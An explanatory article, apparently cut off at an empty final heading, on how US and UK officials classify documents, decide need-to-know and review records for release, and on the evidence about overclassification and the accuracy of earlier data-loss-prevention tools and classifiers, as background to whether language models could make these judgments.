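# Should Language Models Judge How Sensitive a Document Is and Who Needs to See It?

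## What are sensitivity and need-to-know judgments, and how do governments make them?

A sensitivity judgment is a decision about how much harm disclosing a document could do, and so how its holders must mark, protect or redact it. A need-to-know judgment is a decision about whether a particular person requires particular information to do an authorised job. Governments make both kinds every day, as do companies that hold trade secrets or personal data. In the United States, the rules for national security secrets come from President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which is still in force. Michael Thomas, director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the unit of the National Archives that supervises the system, named the order as the governing text in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

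Officials make three decisions about a document, often years apart and on different evidence, although people often talk as though "classifying" it settled everything. An author marks a new document, a reviewer reads an old one before its release, and whoever holds a document decides whether a given colleague may see it.

Suppose that in March 2026 a political officer at a US embassy writes a one-page memo about a planned meeting. The first paragraph summarises the host government's published position on an airfield lease. The second gives the date and place of the ambassador's private meeting with the deputy foreign minister. In the third, the officer notes that the deputy minister has already told the embassy, in confidence, that his government would accept a lower rent than it demands in public. The last paragraph gives the embassy driver's mobile number and mentions that the driver has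 just returned to work after surgery.

### Marking a new document

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information must stay secret, and it requires four conditions. The person deciding must have original classification authority, which Obama limited to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials who receive it in writing. The government must own, produce or control the information. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, including military plans, intelligence sources and methods, foreign government information, and foreign relations. Finally, the official must determine that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe that damage.

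Most of the judgment lies in that last condition, which also determines the level of secrecy. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could cause "damage", Secret if it could cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". The order gives no scale for telling these degrees of damage apart. An official with significant doubt about the need to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower. Obama added that the first of these rules creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Officials may never classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, or to spare an agency embarrassment. A leak does not declassify information, and a set of harmless facts can be classified if together they reveal something new.

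The official must also name a date or event that ends the secrecy. If the official can't determine an earlier one, the default is 10 years, which the official can extend to 25.

The embassy officer has no original classification authority and usually does not need it. Restating information that is already classified, or applying a classification guide, is derivative classification, for which Obama required training every two years but no special authority. A classification guide breaks a subject into its elements and sets a level and a duration for each. An official with the authority to classify at the guide's highest level must personally approve it in writing. The State Department has a guide for the kinds of information that posts abroad most often classify. It includes a caution that the guide does not replace sound judgment about whether to classify information, at what level and for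 how long. If a guide has no entry for what the officer has learned, the officer protects the information provisionally and sends it to an agency with the authority to classify it, which has 30 days to decide.

The memo needs a separate answer for each paragraph, because agencies must show which portions of a document are secret and which are not. The published position needs no protection. The meeting falls under foreign relations, and since its sensitivity may end once it has taken place, a guide could set the secrecy to end then. The minister's remark is harder to classify. If he was passing it on for his government and expected confidence, it is foreign government information, and under the order, disclosing it is presumed to cause damage. If he was speaking on his own account, he may be a confidential source, a category with different consequences later. The paragraph as written may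 not show which of these it was, but the officer knows from having been in the room. Whether the damage would be "serious" depends on how much the airfield matters to Washington and how the host government would react to seeing its bargaining position in a newspaper.

The driver's surgery has no bearing on national security, but the embassy still cannot treat it as public. It is probably controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), the governing rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows agencies to use only the categories that the National Archives has approved and listed in a public registry. Deciding that something is CUI is therefore more like looking up a category than predicting damage. "CUI Basic" has one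 uniform set of controls, while for "CUI Specified" the underlying law sets some or all of the handling rules. The test for access is also looser than need-to-know, because agencies should share CUI when doing so furthers a "lawful Government purpose" and no law or approved restriction prohibits it.

### Reviewing a document for release

A reviewer who opens the memo years later has to ask what harm disclosure could do now. For records of permanent historical value, Obama shifted the burden at 25 years. On 31 December of the twenty-fifth year after its creation, such a record loses its classification whether or not anyone has read it, unless an agency head has exempted specific information in it. The standard for an exemption is stricter than the one for the original marking, since release must "clearly and demonstrably" be expected to do one of nine things:

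- reveal a human intelligence source or certain foreign intelligence relationships, or impair an intelligence method that is in use, available or under development;
- assist in making or using weapons of mass destruction;
- impair US cryptologic systems;
- impair the use of state-of-the-art technology in a US weapon;
- reveal war plans still in effect, or parts of older plans that survive in them;
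- seriously harm relations with a foreign government, or diplomatic activities still under way;
- impair the protection of the President and other protected people;
- seriously impair current emergency plans, or reveal current vulnerabilities of installations and infrastructure;
- violate a statute, treaty or international agreement.

The agency must give at least a year's notice to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a body of senior officials from several departments, and the panel can refuse the exemption. Exempted records lose their protection at 50 years unless they reveal the identities of human sources or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, though agencies can propose other exceptions in extraordinary cases. An agency needs the panel's formal approval to keep anything secret past 75 years.

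Often one reviewer cannot complete a review alone. If a Defense Department file contains the embassy memo, Defense may have to ask the State Department to review its own information, which is called a referral. ISOO (2026) limited referrals under the 25-year rule to agencies with an authorised exemption. The State Department has been trying to receive fewer referrals. *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (Powers, 2026) lets other agencies skip the step for certain information dated 2006 or earlier. They must still refer some material to the Department, including material that could seriously harm foreign relations and material that a treaty may protect (ISOO, 2026).

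The embassy memo reaches its limit on 31 December 2051. By then the date and place of the meeting will probably interest only historians. The third paragraph could still qualify for an exemption, but that depends on what has happened since March 2026: whether the two governments are still arguing about the rent, whether the minister went on to lead his country, and whether those now in power would punish him for what he said. The State Department (2014) called the categories in its declassification guide necessarily broad, because foreign affairs keep changing, and intended the guide for experienced reviewers who know officials' current concerns. A reviewer with only the memo and the guide would lack the facts needed to decide whether the third paragraph is exempt.

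Anyone can request a mandatory declassification review of a classified document without waiting 25 years, as long as they can describe it well enough for the agency to find it. The agency has a year to make its first decision and 180 days to answer an internal appeal. Under the procedures that ISOO (2026) set out in August, a requester who is refused or gets no answer in time can go to the appeals panel. ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals waiting for the panel. The panel's decisions set precedents, and agencies must revise their guides to match, so an official using an old edition may withhold information the panel has already released. In exceptional cases, an agency head may also release information that still meets every test for secrecy if the public interest outweighs the damage.

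The more familiar route is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can request federal records and agencies may withhold only what falls under nine exemptions. ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, lists the first seven as classified information, internal agency rules and practices, information that another statute protects, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, legally privileged communications within and between agencies, personal privacy, and certain law enforcement records. The last two cover bank supervision and geological data about wells. According to the Defense Health Agency's *FOIA Exemptions*, agencies may withhold exempt information only when they reasonably foresee harm to the interest that the exemption protects. Exemption 1 also requires more than a classification stamp. The information must be "in fact properly classified",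 a condition quoted in *FOIA*, a page from CSOSA, Washington's federal probation agency. The Code of Federal Regulations likewise directs agencies to decide FOIA requests for CUI on the content of the information, whatever its marking. If a journalist asked for the embassy memo in 2028, the reviewer would release the first paragraph, would have to judge the third afresh under Exemption 1, and would almost certainly remove the driver's medical details under Exemption 6, for personal privacy.

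### Deciding who may read it

The third decision is whether a particular person may see the information, and it does not change the marking. Obama set three conditions for access to classified information: an agency must have found the person eligible, commonly called having a clearance; the person must have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement; and the person must have a need-to-know. He defined need-to-know as a determination within the executive branch that a prospective recipient "requires access to specific classified information" to perform or assist in a lawful and authorised governmental function. In daily practice, the holder of the document makes that determination.

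Two officers at the embassy both hold Secret clearances and have signed the agreement. One needs the minister's remark to draft the ambassador's talking points, and therefore has a need to know. The other issues visas and is only curious about the memo, and therefore does not. A third case is less clear. A cost analyst at the Pentagon who is preparing a budget for the airfield needs the likely rent but not the name of the man who disclosed it, so the memo's holder could send her an extract. To decide any of these requests, the holder has to know what the person's task is, who assigned it, and whether something less than the full memo would do. The memo contains none of this information, which can change within a week, for instance if the visa officer joins the negotiating team.

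Agencies must also make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the three conditions, so refusing too often is a failure under the order too. They may waive the need-to-know condition for historical researchers and for former presidents and senior appointees, with written findings and other safeguards.

### The British scheme

In Britain, the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) places everything the government handles in one of three tiers, OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET, with no equivalent of the American Confidential. Most information is OFFICIAL, and an OFFICIAL document whose compromise would probably cause moderate damage carries the extra marking -SENSITIVE. The tier depends on both the potential harm and who is likely to want the information. SECRET, for example, is meant for information at risk from a determined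 and well-resourced adversary, such as a capable foreign state. The person with authority over a document's creation or distribution chooses its tier, so the power to classify is not limited to a small class of officials. Other users can challenge that choice if they give reasons.

Some of the British descriptions of harm are more concrete than the American ones. For relations with friendly countries, the SECRET tier refers to damage "resulting in formal protest or sanction", whereas OFFICIAL covers moderate, short-term damage. A British diplomat with the same memo could at least ask whether the host government would lodge a protest. The Cabinet Office pairs need-to-know with a "need-to-share", and an author can restrict a particularly sensitive paper to named individuals. As in the United States, a classification does not in itself justify withholding a document. Officials must consider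 each request under the UK's Freedom of Information Act on its merits. Departments assess what sensitivity remains in historical records at 20 years and decide whether to release them.

### Asking a language model

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. Developers train it further to follow instructions, so a user can paste in a document, ask a question about it and get a written answer. The model can draw on the text it receives and on patterns it learned in training. Some systems can also search files or the web.

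Sometimes the user gives the model only the text of the memo and asks, for example, whether it should be Secret. This resembles original classification, except that the model has no authority and can draw only on the text and its training. It may well identify a minister's confidential remark as something governments usually protect, but it cannot determine from the text whether the embassy announced the meeting yesterday.

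If the user adds a classification guide, the task becomes closer to derivative classification. The model has to match passages to entries in the guide, and it can name the entry it relied on so a human reviewer can check it. But guides can themselves be classified. The State Department's regulations in the 2011 Code of Federal Regulations, since replaced, described the department's guide as the primary authority for documents its staff created and listed the guide itself as Confidential. An agency could use a guide like that only on a system approved for classified material.

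The third method is to train the model on past decisions. Developers collect documents with the markings or redactions that officials gave them, and adjust the model until its answers closely match the officials' decisions. The model can learn an office's unwritten habits, but it will also learn the office's mistakes, and older decisions reflect the harms that existed when they were made. An agency can combine the methods, for example by giving a current guide to a model trained on older decisions. None of the methods is enough for an access decision unless someone also supplies facts about the person asking.

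### Counting the errors

A model or a human reviewer can mistakenly judge sensitive material safe to disclose (a false release) or harmless material sensitive (a false withholding). A false withholding made when marking a new document is called overclassification. The table gives invented counts for a tool that reads 1,000 documents, of which 100 are sensitive.

| | Sensitive | Harmless | Total |
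|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the document | 90 | 60 (false withholding) | 150 |
| Tool passes the document | 10 (false release) | 840 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of all sensitive documents that the tool finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are sensitive, here 90 out of 150, or 60%. Overall accuracy is 93%, but accuracy means little when sensitive documents are rare, because a tool that flagged nothing would score 90% on the same collection with a recall of zero.

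Many tools give each document a score and flag those above a threshold. Changing the threshold lets an agency trade false releases for false withholdings, or the reverse. Suppose the agency lowers it until the tool flags 400 documents, including 98 of the 100 sensitive ones. Recall rises to 98% and false releases fall from 10 to 2, but precision drops below 25% and the tool now withholds 302 harmless documents. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each type of error does. An agency cannot make a source's name secret again once it is public, but it can correct a false withholding if a second reader reviews the document.

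A tool's score also depends on whether testers count documents or paragraphs. Flagging the whole embassy memo would be correct for the document but not for every paragraph, because the tool would withhold the host government's published position along with the minister's remark. The columns headed "Sensitive" and "Harmless" also assume that somebody knows the right answer. Testers usually take it from an official's earlier decision, so a recall of 90% means the tool flagged nine in ten of the documents that this official thought sensitive.

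## How often do people get these judgments wrong, and why?

A tool that reproduces officials' past decisions is only useful if those decisions were mostly right, and published estimates of how often they were wrong vary enormously. Government auditors who check classified documents against the rules find faulty paperwork in a third or more of them but plainly excessive secrecy in very few, about 3% in one large sample. When researchers appeal against a refusal to declassify, the appeals panel usually releases at least some more material. Former officials have estimated that between half and nine tenths of secrets are unnecessary. The figures differ mostly because auditors, appeals panels and former officials were answering different questions about different documents.

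### Audits of classified documents

For its *2009 Report to the President*, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) reviewed 1,565 recent documents from 15 agencies, with at least 100 from each. Each agency had made at least 10,000 derivative classification decisions in a year. ISOO found discrepancies in 65% of the documents, many of them marking faults such as a chart with no classification label. It called the classification itself "questionable" in 35% of the documents. This total includes the 3% of documents that were overclassified, the 18% in which the author had not named the classifier or the source of the decision, and the 14% in which the author had drawn on several sources without listing them. For most of the questionable documents, then, the auditors could not trace the decision, so the review doesn't show whether those documents needed to be classified.

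Other ISOO samples look similar. In visits to three agencies in the same year, its inspectors questioned the classification of just over 17% of 646 documents. ISOO's *1991 Annual Report* reported only one clear-cut case of overclassification in a sample from the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, and none in 1,461 documents at two military commands. In the most recent figures, from ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), inspectors found errors in 34% of 161 documents at five agencies, most often a missing list of sources. That sample is small, and four of the five agencies mainly used other agencies' secrets, so the result is weak evidence about the Pentagon or the CIA. ISOO gave no separate figure for overclassification.

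The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required a second set of audits, in which inspectors general checked how their own agencies classified information. Thirteen of them reported in 2013 and again in 2016, according to the *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019) from their joint council, CIGIE. At the Justice Department, auditors found 357 marking errors in a sample of 141 documents, Courthouse News reported. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2013) concluded that the department had adequate procedures but had not administered them effectively. At the Environmental Protection Agency, none of 19 derivatively classified documents fully met the requirements, though one of the faults was a single slash in a marking that needed two. The health department did better, as the title of the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Originally and Derivatively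 Classified Documents Met Most Federal Requirements* indicates.

Critics thought most of this missed the point. *IG Finds Classification Program at EPA Full of Errors*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which long followed government secrecy, accused the EPA's inspector general of taking a deliberately superficial view. Congress had not defined overclassification in the Act. *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013), on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a non-governmental research group, argued that the larger problem was that too many documents meet the standards for secrecy but still should not be secret.

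Suppose the guide makes every private remark about base rents Secret. An officer who follows it when marking the embassy memo would pass an audit, even if the rent dispute ended years ago and nobody would now care. The 3% figure therefore measures how often officials visibly broke the rules, and an unnecessary rule in a guide would not affect it.

### What happens on appeal

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) does ask whether information still needs protection. From 1996 to fiscal year 2015, it reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released additional information from over 1,800 of them, about three quarters, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). The proportion varies a lot from year to year. The table combines early totals from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) with figures from ISCAP's *Federal Panel Releases Communiqué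 For 2002* (2003), Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), a presentation by ISCAP (2019) and ISOO's 2025 report.

| Period | Cases decided | Released in full | Released in part | Refusal upheld | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From May 1996 (early totals) | 151 documents | 54% | 29% | 17% | ISOO |
| 2002 | 101 documents | 11% | 55% | 34% | ISCAP |
| Fiscal 2017 | 50 appeals | 58% | 35% | 7% | Unredacted |
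| Fiscal 2018 | 145 documents | 38% | 39% | 23% | ISCAP |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 documents | 25% | 28% | 47% | ISCAP |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 documents | 61% | 18% | 21% | ISOO |

The requesters choose the cases, so these figures are not the error rate for classified documents in general. A small group of experienced researchers files most of the appeals, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024). They look for documents of historical interest and presumably have a good sense of which refusals are weak.

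By the time a case reaches the panel, agencies have also released the easy material. ISOO reported that agencies processed about 3.1 million pages under mandatory declassification review between 1996 and 2009, releasing 62% in full and 29% in part. Over the same years, they reviewed only 66,555 pages on internal appeal. The panel therefore receives a small number of contested pages, the ones officials probably disagree about most.

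In fiscal 2024 the panel fully declassified a set of documents on American involvement in Laos in 1961, all of which had previously been classified in full. Their release six decades later doesn't show that the official who marked them in 1961 was wrong, because documents can become less sensitive over time. And a document counts as released "in part" whether the panel declassifies one sentence or forty pages.

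The same objections apply to another popular statistic. In *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, Goitein and Shapiro (2011) noted that agencies release at least something in response to 92% of mandatory review requests. They took this as support for officials' complaints about needless secrecy. The figure shows that a great deal of old material stays secret until someone asks for it, but it doesn't show that 92% of secrets were mistakes.

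### Where "half" and "nine tenths" come from

The most quoted figures are estimates by people who had worked with secrets. Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, thought only 10% of classification was for "legitimate protection of secrets". A senior Defense Department official under George W. Bush put overclassification at 50%. In 1970 a Defense Science Board task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz wrote that the volume of classified scientific and technical information could usefully fall by perhaps as much as 90%. Senator John Kerry, whose committee had looked through thousands of classified pages on missing servicemen, said in 1993 that no more than a couple of hundred had any current importance, though this doesn't show whether the original markings were justified.

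Goitein and Shapiro collected these statements but report no sample or count behind any of them. They later use a rate of "50 percent or more" to reason about how much money reform would save. Testimony from people who had handled secret documents is decent evidence that much secrecy is needless, but it can't support any particular percentage.

### Whether reviewers agree with each other

Nobody appears to have published a study measuring how often officials agree when they independently judge the same classified documents. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how well a model performs compared with people. If two experienced reviewers would agree on 85% of paragraphs, a model that agreed with one of them on 85% would be doing about as well as a colleague, and a model that agreed on 97% would have learned that reviewer's habits as well as the rules.

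Appeals provide some indirect evidence of how often these judgments are wrong. ISOO found that when requesters appealed within an agency between 1996 and 2009, the agency released at least part of 60% of the pages it had first refused. In fiscal 2009, the figure was 74%. The second reviewers were not independent, since they knew the first decision and that the requester disputed it. Some of the information had also become less sensitive by then. The 60% is best read as a sign that agencies reverse many refusals, at least in part, on appeal.

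ISOO also checked completed declassification reviews at 19 agencies in 2009. In the samples from three agencies, reviewers had missed information that belonged to another agency and needed that agency's approval for release. Reviewers at five had referred documents to agencies that had no say in their release, and reviewers at two had claimed exemptions they weren't entitled to. ISOO counted agencies here, so an agency with one bad document counted the same as an agency with fifty.

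Reviewers can reach very different decisions about the same document. In 2004 the Defense Intelligence Agency blacked out parts of a biographical sketch of the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, including the facts that he drank scotch and pisco sours and liked parties. The Clinton administration had already declassified the same document. *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in September 2026, says it is not unusual for the State Department to approve a release and the CIA to overrule it. It attributes this to a lack of objective standards. That may be right, but the two agencies also know different things. A CIA reviewer might recognise a source in a sentence that looks harmless to a diplomat.

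### Why officials mark too much

The usual explanation for overclassification is that officials' incentives all favor it. In 1997 the bipartisan Moynihan Commission described a culture of secrecy in the executive branch so entrenched that only legislation could change it. Goitein and Shapiro explain that an official who fails to protect a real secret risks punishment and public blame, while one who classifies a harmless page almost never faces any consequence, because agencies have no reliable way to find out who does it. Colleagues also have little reason to object. FAS's *Basic Failures Abound in Classification Program* reported 436 formal challenges by insiders in one year, up from 275, at a time when agencies were making more than 20 million classification decisions annually.

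Some officials have also used secrecy to protect themselves. A 1947 memo at the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to keep secret any document on human radiation experiments that might hurt public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Such abuse does great damage, but it probably doesn't explain most routine markings. Goitein and Shapiro proposed that officials write a short explanation each time they classify something, expecting that people who must justify secrecy will use it less. FAS's *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011) doubted that this would reduce classification, because an official who sincerely believes a paragraph is dangerous can easily explain why.

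Copying probably accounts for far more documents. In fiscal 2017, the last year with government-wide counts, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, about 840 for every original. If one original decision is too broad, hundreds of people may faithfully repeat the mistake, and a model trained on their documents would learn it too. People do much of this copying without thinking. One agency told ISOO that it had created hundreds of classified documents, and inspectors found that most were email replies or forwards.

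Authors also tend to mark a whole document because of one detail. The Moynihan Commission found a memo about an agency's "family day" that was Confidential only because its signer was under cover. Without the name, it would have been unclassified. Marking each paragraph separately should limit the problem, but a diplomat still marked a paragraph on the customs of a three-day Dagestani wedding as Confidential in a 2006 cable from Russia.

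Classification guides are supposed to spare officials these judgments, but many are poor. ISOO examined nine in fiscal 2024, from the State Department, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and found only one with no deficiency. Two failed to give a classification level for each element of information. Three lacked specific reasons or authority, which left the decision to the person using the guide. At another agency, the guide was fully compliant, but none of the employees whom inspectors interviewed used it or knew it existed. A busy official with no usable guide has good reason to copy the marking on the last similar document, and Moynihan described low-level staff as stamping documents by rote.

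Reviewers also have little time when documents come up for release. Barack Obama's presidential library has 250 terabytes of digital records, compared with 4 terabytes in Bill Clinton's, according to *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024). For fiscal 2024, agencies reported the equivalent of only 1,384 full-time staff working mainly on declassification, of whom 390 handled the automatic 25-year reviews.

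### What the errors cost

The best-known harm from too much secrecy is the failure to share intelligence before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA had not told the FBI that one future hijacker had entered the United States and that another had obtained a visa. It warned that security rules encouraged both overclassification and excessive compartmentation, which is the walling off of information within and between agencies. It also criticised the requirement to demonstrate a need to know before information could be shared, because it rested on the assumption that the danger of a leak outweighed the benefit of wider circulation. The case is at least as much about access as about overclassification, though it is often cited as an example of the latter. Even with a lower marking, the information would not have reached an FBI agent unless somebody at the CIA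 had realised that the agent needed it.

The police chief of Washington, DC, told Congress that federal agencies sometimes classified information too highly for her department to receive it. Secrecy can also protect bad decisions from criticism. After 2001, Justice Department lawyers wrote secret opinions that narrowed the legal definition of torture, and other government lawyers had no chance to test the reasoning. A new head of their office withdrew the opinions after concluding they were flawed.

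The financial cost of overclassification is harder to establish. Agencies spent $10.17 billion on classification in fiscal 2010, excluding the CIA and several other intelligence agencies, but that sum includes protecting real secrets. Goitein and Shapiro knew of no study of how much money reducing overclassification would save. More recent data may be less reliable. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on security clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and ISOO could not tell whether the spending had changed or only the way agencies accounted for it.

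There is less evidence on the opposite error, failing to mark sensitive information, partly because unmarked secrets are hard to find by auditing marked documents. In November 2026 an inspector general reported that staff at the Public Buildings Service, which manages federal property, "lack a clear understanding" of the requirements for sensitive contracting information (quoted in Will, 2026, *Government's landlord scrutinized for its handling of sensitive contracting information*). The service had recently lost staff. In fiscal 2024, three organisations and one private individual told ISOO that they had found possibly classified records outside government control.

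A single mistaken release can do far more damage than anything in those cases. After President Trump said in 2026 that Bill Pulte, a senior appointee, could declassify whatever he wanted, a former official said that careless releases could ruin cyber tools, harm foreign relationships and get people killed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*).

### The argument for caution

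The strongest reason to mark cautiously is that exposing a source does much more harm than needlessly classifying a memo. If it does 1,000 times as much harm, it makes sense to classify the memo whenever the chance of exposing someone is greater than about one in 1,000. An official who follows this rule will make the right choice each time, even though the great majority of those choices will turn out to have been too careful. On this view, a high rate of needless classification is expected even when officials judge well.

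The official also can't know what an adversary already has. Klein argued that language models make this problem worse. A foreign service could train a model on stolen and declassified American documents, then use it to guess what lies behind a redaction from the surrounding text and even the length of the black box. Most guesses might be wrong, but human analysts could discard those and follow up the few good ones. Klein offered no test of how well this works. He warned that a release that looks safe today might not be safe against next year's models, and models have improved a great deal since he wrote. Yet he called a drastic cut in transparency "deeply misguided", because intelligence agencies depend on public trust. Instead, he wanted agencies to attack their own redactions with models before release and, in new documents, to replace black boxes with short descriptions of what they removed.

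The argument from unequal harms wrongly assumes that each needless marking does the same small amount of harm. The harm grows as markings accumulate. More people need clearances to do ordinary jobs (more than 2.4 million held them in 2009), and staff who see trivial secrets every day stop taking the markings seriously. As Justice Potter Stewart wrote, "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". Obama's order favors restraint for new documents, since it requires officials with significant doubt not to classify. The case for caution is much stronger for old documents that may name a living source.

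### Current proposals for reform

The government no longer knows how many secrets it creates. ISOO stopped publishing government-wide counts after 2017 because agencies' data were too unreliable. It reported that 1,661 officials had original classification authority in fiscal 2024, and judged that many of them don't need it. At one agency, four officials with this authority had made no classification or declassification decision in nearly 15 years.

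In a September 2026 article, the Knight First Amendment Institute urged Congress to take over classification policy from the President and have a task force define "damage to the national security" strictly. It also proposed financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, rewards for staff who successfully challenge a marking, and a "declassification tax" that would require each agency to spend an amount equal to 10% of its annual classification spending on declassification. The penalties would finally give senior officials something to lose from excess secrecy. They would also require measuring overclassification at each agency, which existing audits have never really done.

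The Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body that Congress created, made overclassification and common standards its priorities in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The board wants a modern, centralised system for managing classified records. It has also pressed for the release of a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence that presidents received about al-Qaeda before the 2001 attacks, and of 17 interviews by the 9/11 Commission. All were still secret when the board reported in May 2026, although the Commission had wanted the public to see them.

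The National Security Council's staff began reviewing the rules for classified information and CUI in 2022 but had produced no new policy by the end of fiscal 2024. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* described a Pentagon request for Congress to let the defense secretary withhold CUI from the public. Under the present rules, a CUI marking does not determine whether a requester gets a record.

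## What did earlier automatic tools get right and wrong?

Organisations automated parts of this work long before language models could follow instructions. Most used data-loss-prevention (DLP) tools, which scan files and messages for sensitive content and block, label or report what they find. These tools have worked well on information with a fixed format, such as card numbers, and on copies of documents that somebody had already identified as sensitive. They have worked badly on passages that are sensitive because of what they mean, and they can raise far more alerts than anyone has time to read.

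### How the tools recognise sensitive text

The simplest method is to search for a pattern of characters. To find payment card numbers, for example, a tool looks for a run of 16 digits and then tests it with the Luhn rule, a checksum that card issuers build into their numbers. Starting from the right, the tool doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. A valid number has a total ending in zero. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30, and changing any single digit would make it fail. Only about one in ten random 16-digit strings passes, so the rule removes most accidental matches with order numbers or serial numbers.

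US Social Security numbers have no checksum to distinguish them from other nine-digit numbers. *The First Phase of the Data Loss Prevention Solution Is Working* (2019), an audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) by its inspector general, TIGTA, reports that the agency's rules for finding these numbers in outgoing email also matched nine-digit postal codes. The rules also look for nearby keywords such as "SSN", and staff have excluded harmless data that kept triggering them. In the auditors' tests, the email filter generally blocked the common types of personal data it was meant to block. But anyone can defeat a basic pattern rule by spelling out the digits or encrypting the file. Such a rule would also miss the minister's remark about the rent in the embassy memo, although it would find the driver's mobile number.

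Word lists extend the search to terms such as project codenames and classification markings. Governments use them in filters, often called guards, between networks of different classification. When someone moves a file from a Secret network to an unclassified one, the guard compares its text with a list of "dirty words" and, if it finds a match, stops the file or sends it to a human reviewer. This is a good way to catch a file whose sender forgot that the header says SECRET. But if an officer retypes the minister's remark into a new, unmarked email, the list may contain nothing that matches. The guard may also stop harmless files, such as an article about secret ballots, and a longer list will stop more of these as well as more leaks. Agencies do not appear to have published error rates for these filters.

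Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list. At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, staff periodically worked with each business unit to agree on keywords and patterns. The employee who ran the tool told auditors that this had limited success because the agency had no common standard for protecting different kinds of data, according to FDIC OIG's *The FDIC’s Process for Identifying and Reporting Major Information Security Incidents* (2016).

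Fingerprinting starts with documents the organisation already knows are sensitive. The tool uses a hash function to turn each one into a short string of characters that is practically unique to it, then hashes outgoing files and compares the results with the stored strings. An exact copy always matches, and an unrelated file almost never does. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, so many tools also fingerprint short, overlapping stretches of text, which lets them catch a paragraph pasted into a new document. Neither method can recognise a paraphrase, a translation or a newly written secret.

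A trained text classifier can at least try to judge a document it hasn't seen before. It is a statistical model that learns from examples which words tend to appear in sensitive documents. A simple one gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a document and flags it if the total passes a threshold. In *Keeping the Good Stuff In*, a paper from Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratory, Yerazunis, Kato and colleagues (2010) adapted a spam filter to detect confidential outgoing email. They tested it on more than 10,000 Japanese emails classified by hand. Their best combination of filters found over 99.9% of the confidential ones, with a false-alarm rate below 6%, and they reported nearly a hundred times the recall of hand-written patterns.

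For their 2011 paper *Text Classification for Data Loss Prevention*, Hart, Manadhata and Johnson trained classifiers on confidential documents from WikiLeaks and other archives. They reported that the classifiers missed fewer than 3% of the sensitive documents, and that fewer than 1% of the documents the classifiers flagged were harmless. Their slides list them under the research laboratory of Symantec, which sold data loss prevention software.

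These classifiers may have done so well partly because the documents still contained their classification markings. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, point out that Hart and colleagues described no procedure for removing them. In their own tests on leaked US diplomatic cables, a simple classifier was 99% accurate on the raw text, but 86% accurate on a set stripped of markings such as the "(S)" that opens a Secret paragraph. The best model they tried, an early language model called BERT, reached 89% and missed about 13% of the sensitive cables. The two sets of cables may have differed in other ways, so the markings may not explain the whole drop.

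*Data loss prevention based on text classification in controlled environments*, from Norway's defence research establishment, identified another gap. Researchers had done little to test classifiers on sensitive text that someone had summarised, rewritten or pasted into another document, as an employee leaking on purpose might well do.

### Why false alarms pile up

Suppose an organisation's staff send 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are leaks. A tool that catches 95% of the leaks and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages would raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A reviewer who spent three minutes on each alarm would need more than 500 hours to check them all, and the tool would still have missed five leaks.

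Catching every leak would hardly help, because it would add only five true alarms to the same 9,999 false ones. How often the tool flags harmless messages matters much more.

| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Hart and colleagues' figure of 1% is the share of flagged documents that were harmless, which depends on what share of the test collection is sensitive. If half is, a classifier with that figure and 97% recall wrongly flags about 1% of the harmless documents. On the million messages above, it would raise about 9,800 false alarms. The Japanese filter, at 6%, would raise about 60,000.

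This problem is much smaller in release review, because sensitive documents are more common in the files reviewers read. If 100 of 1,000 records are sensitive, a tool that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 95 true alarms and 9 false ones.

### What auditors found

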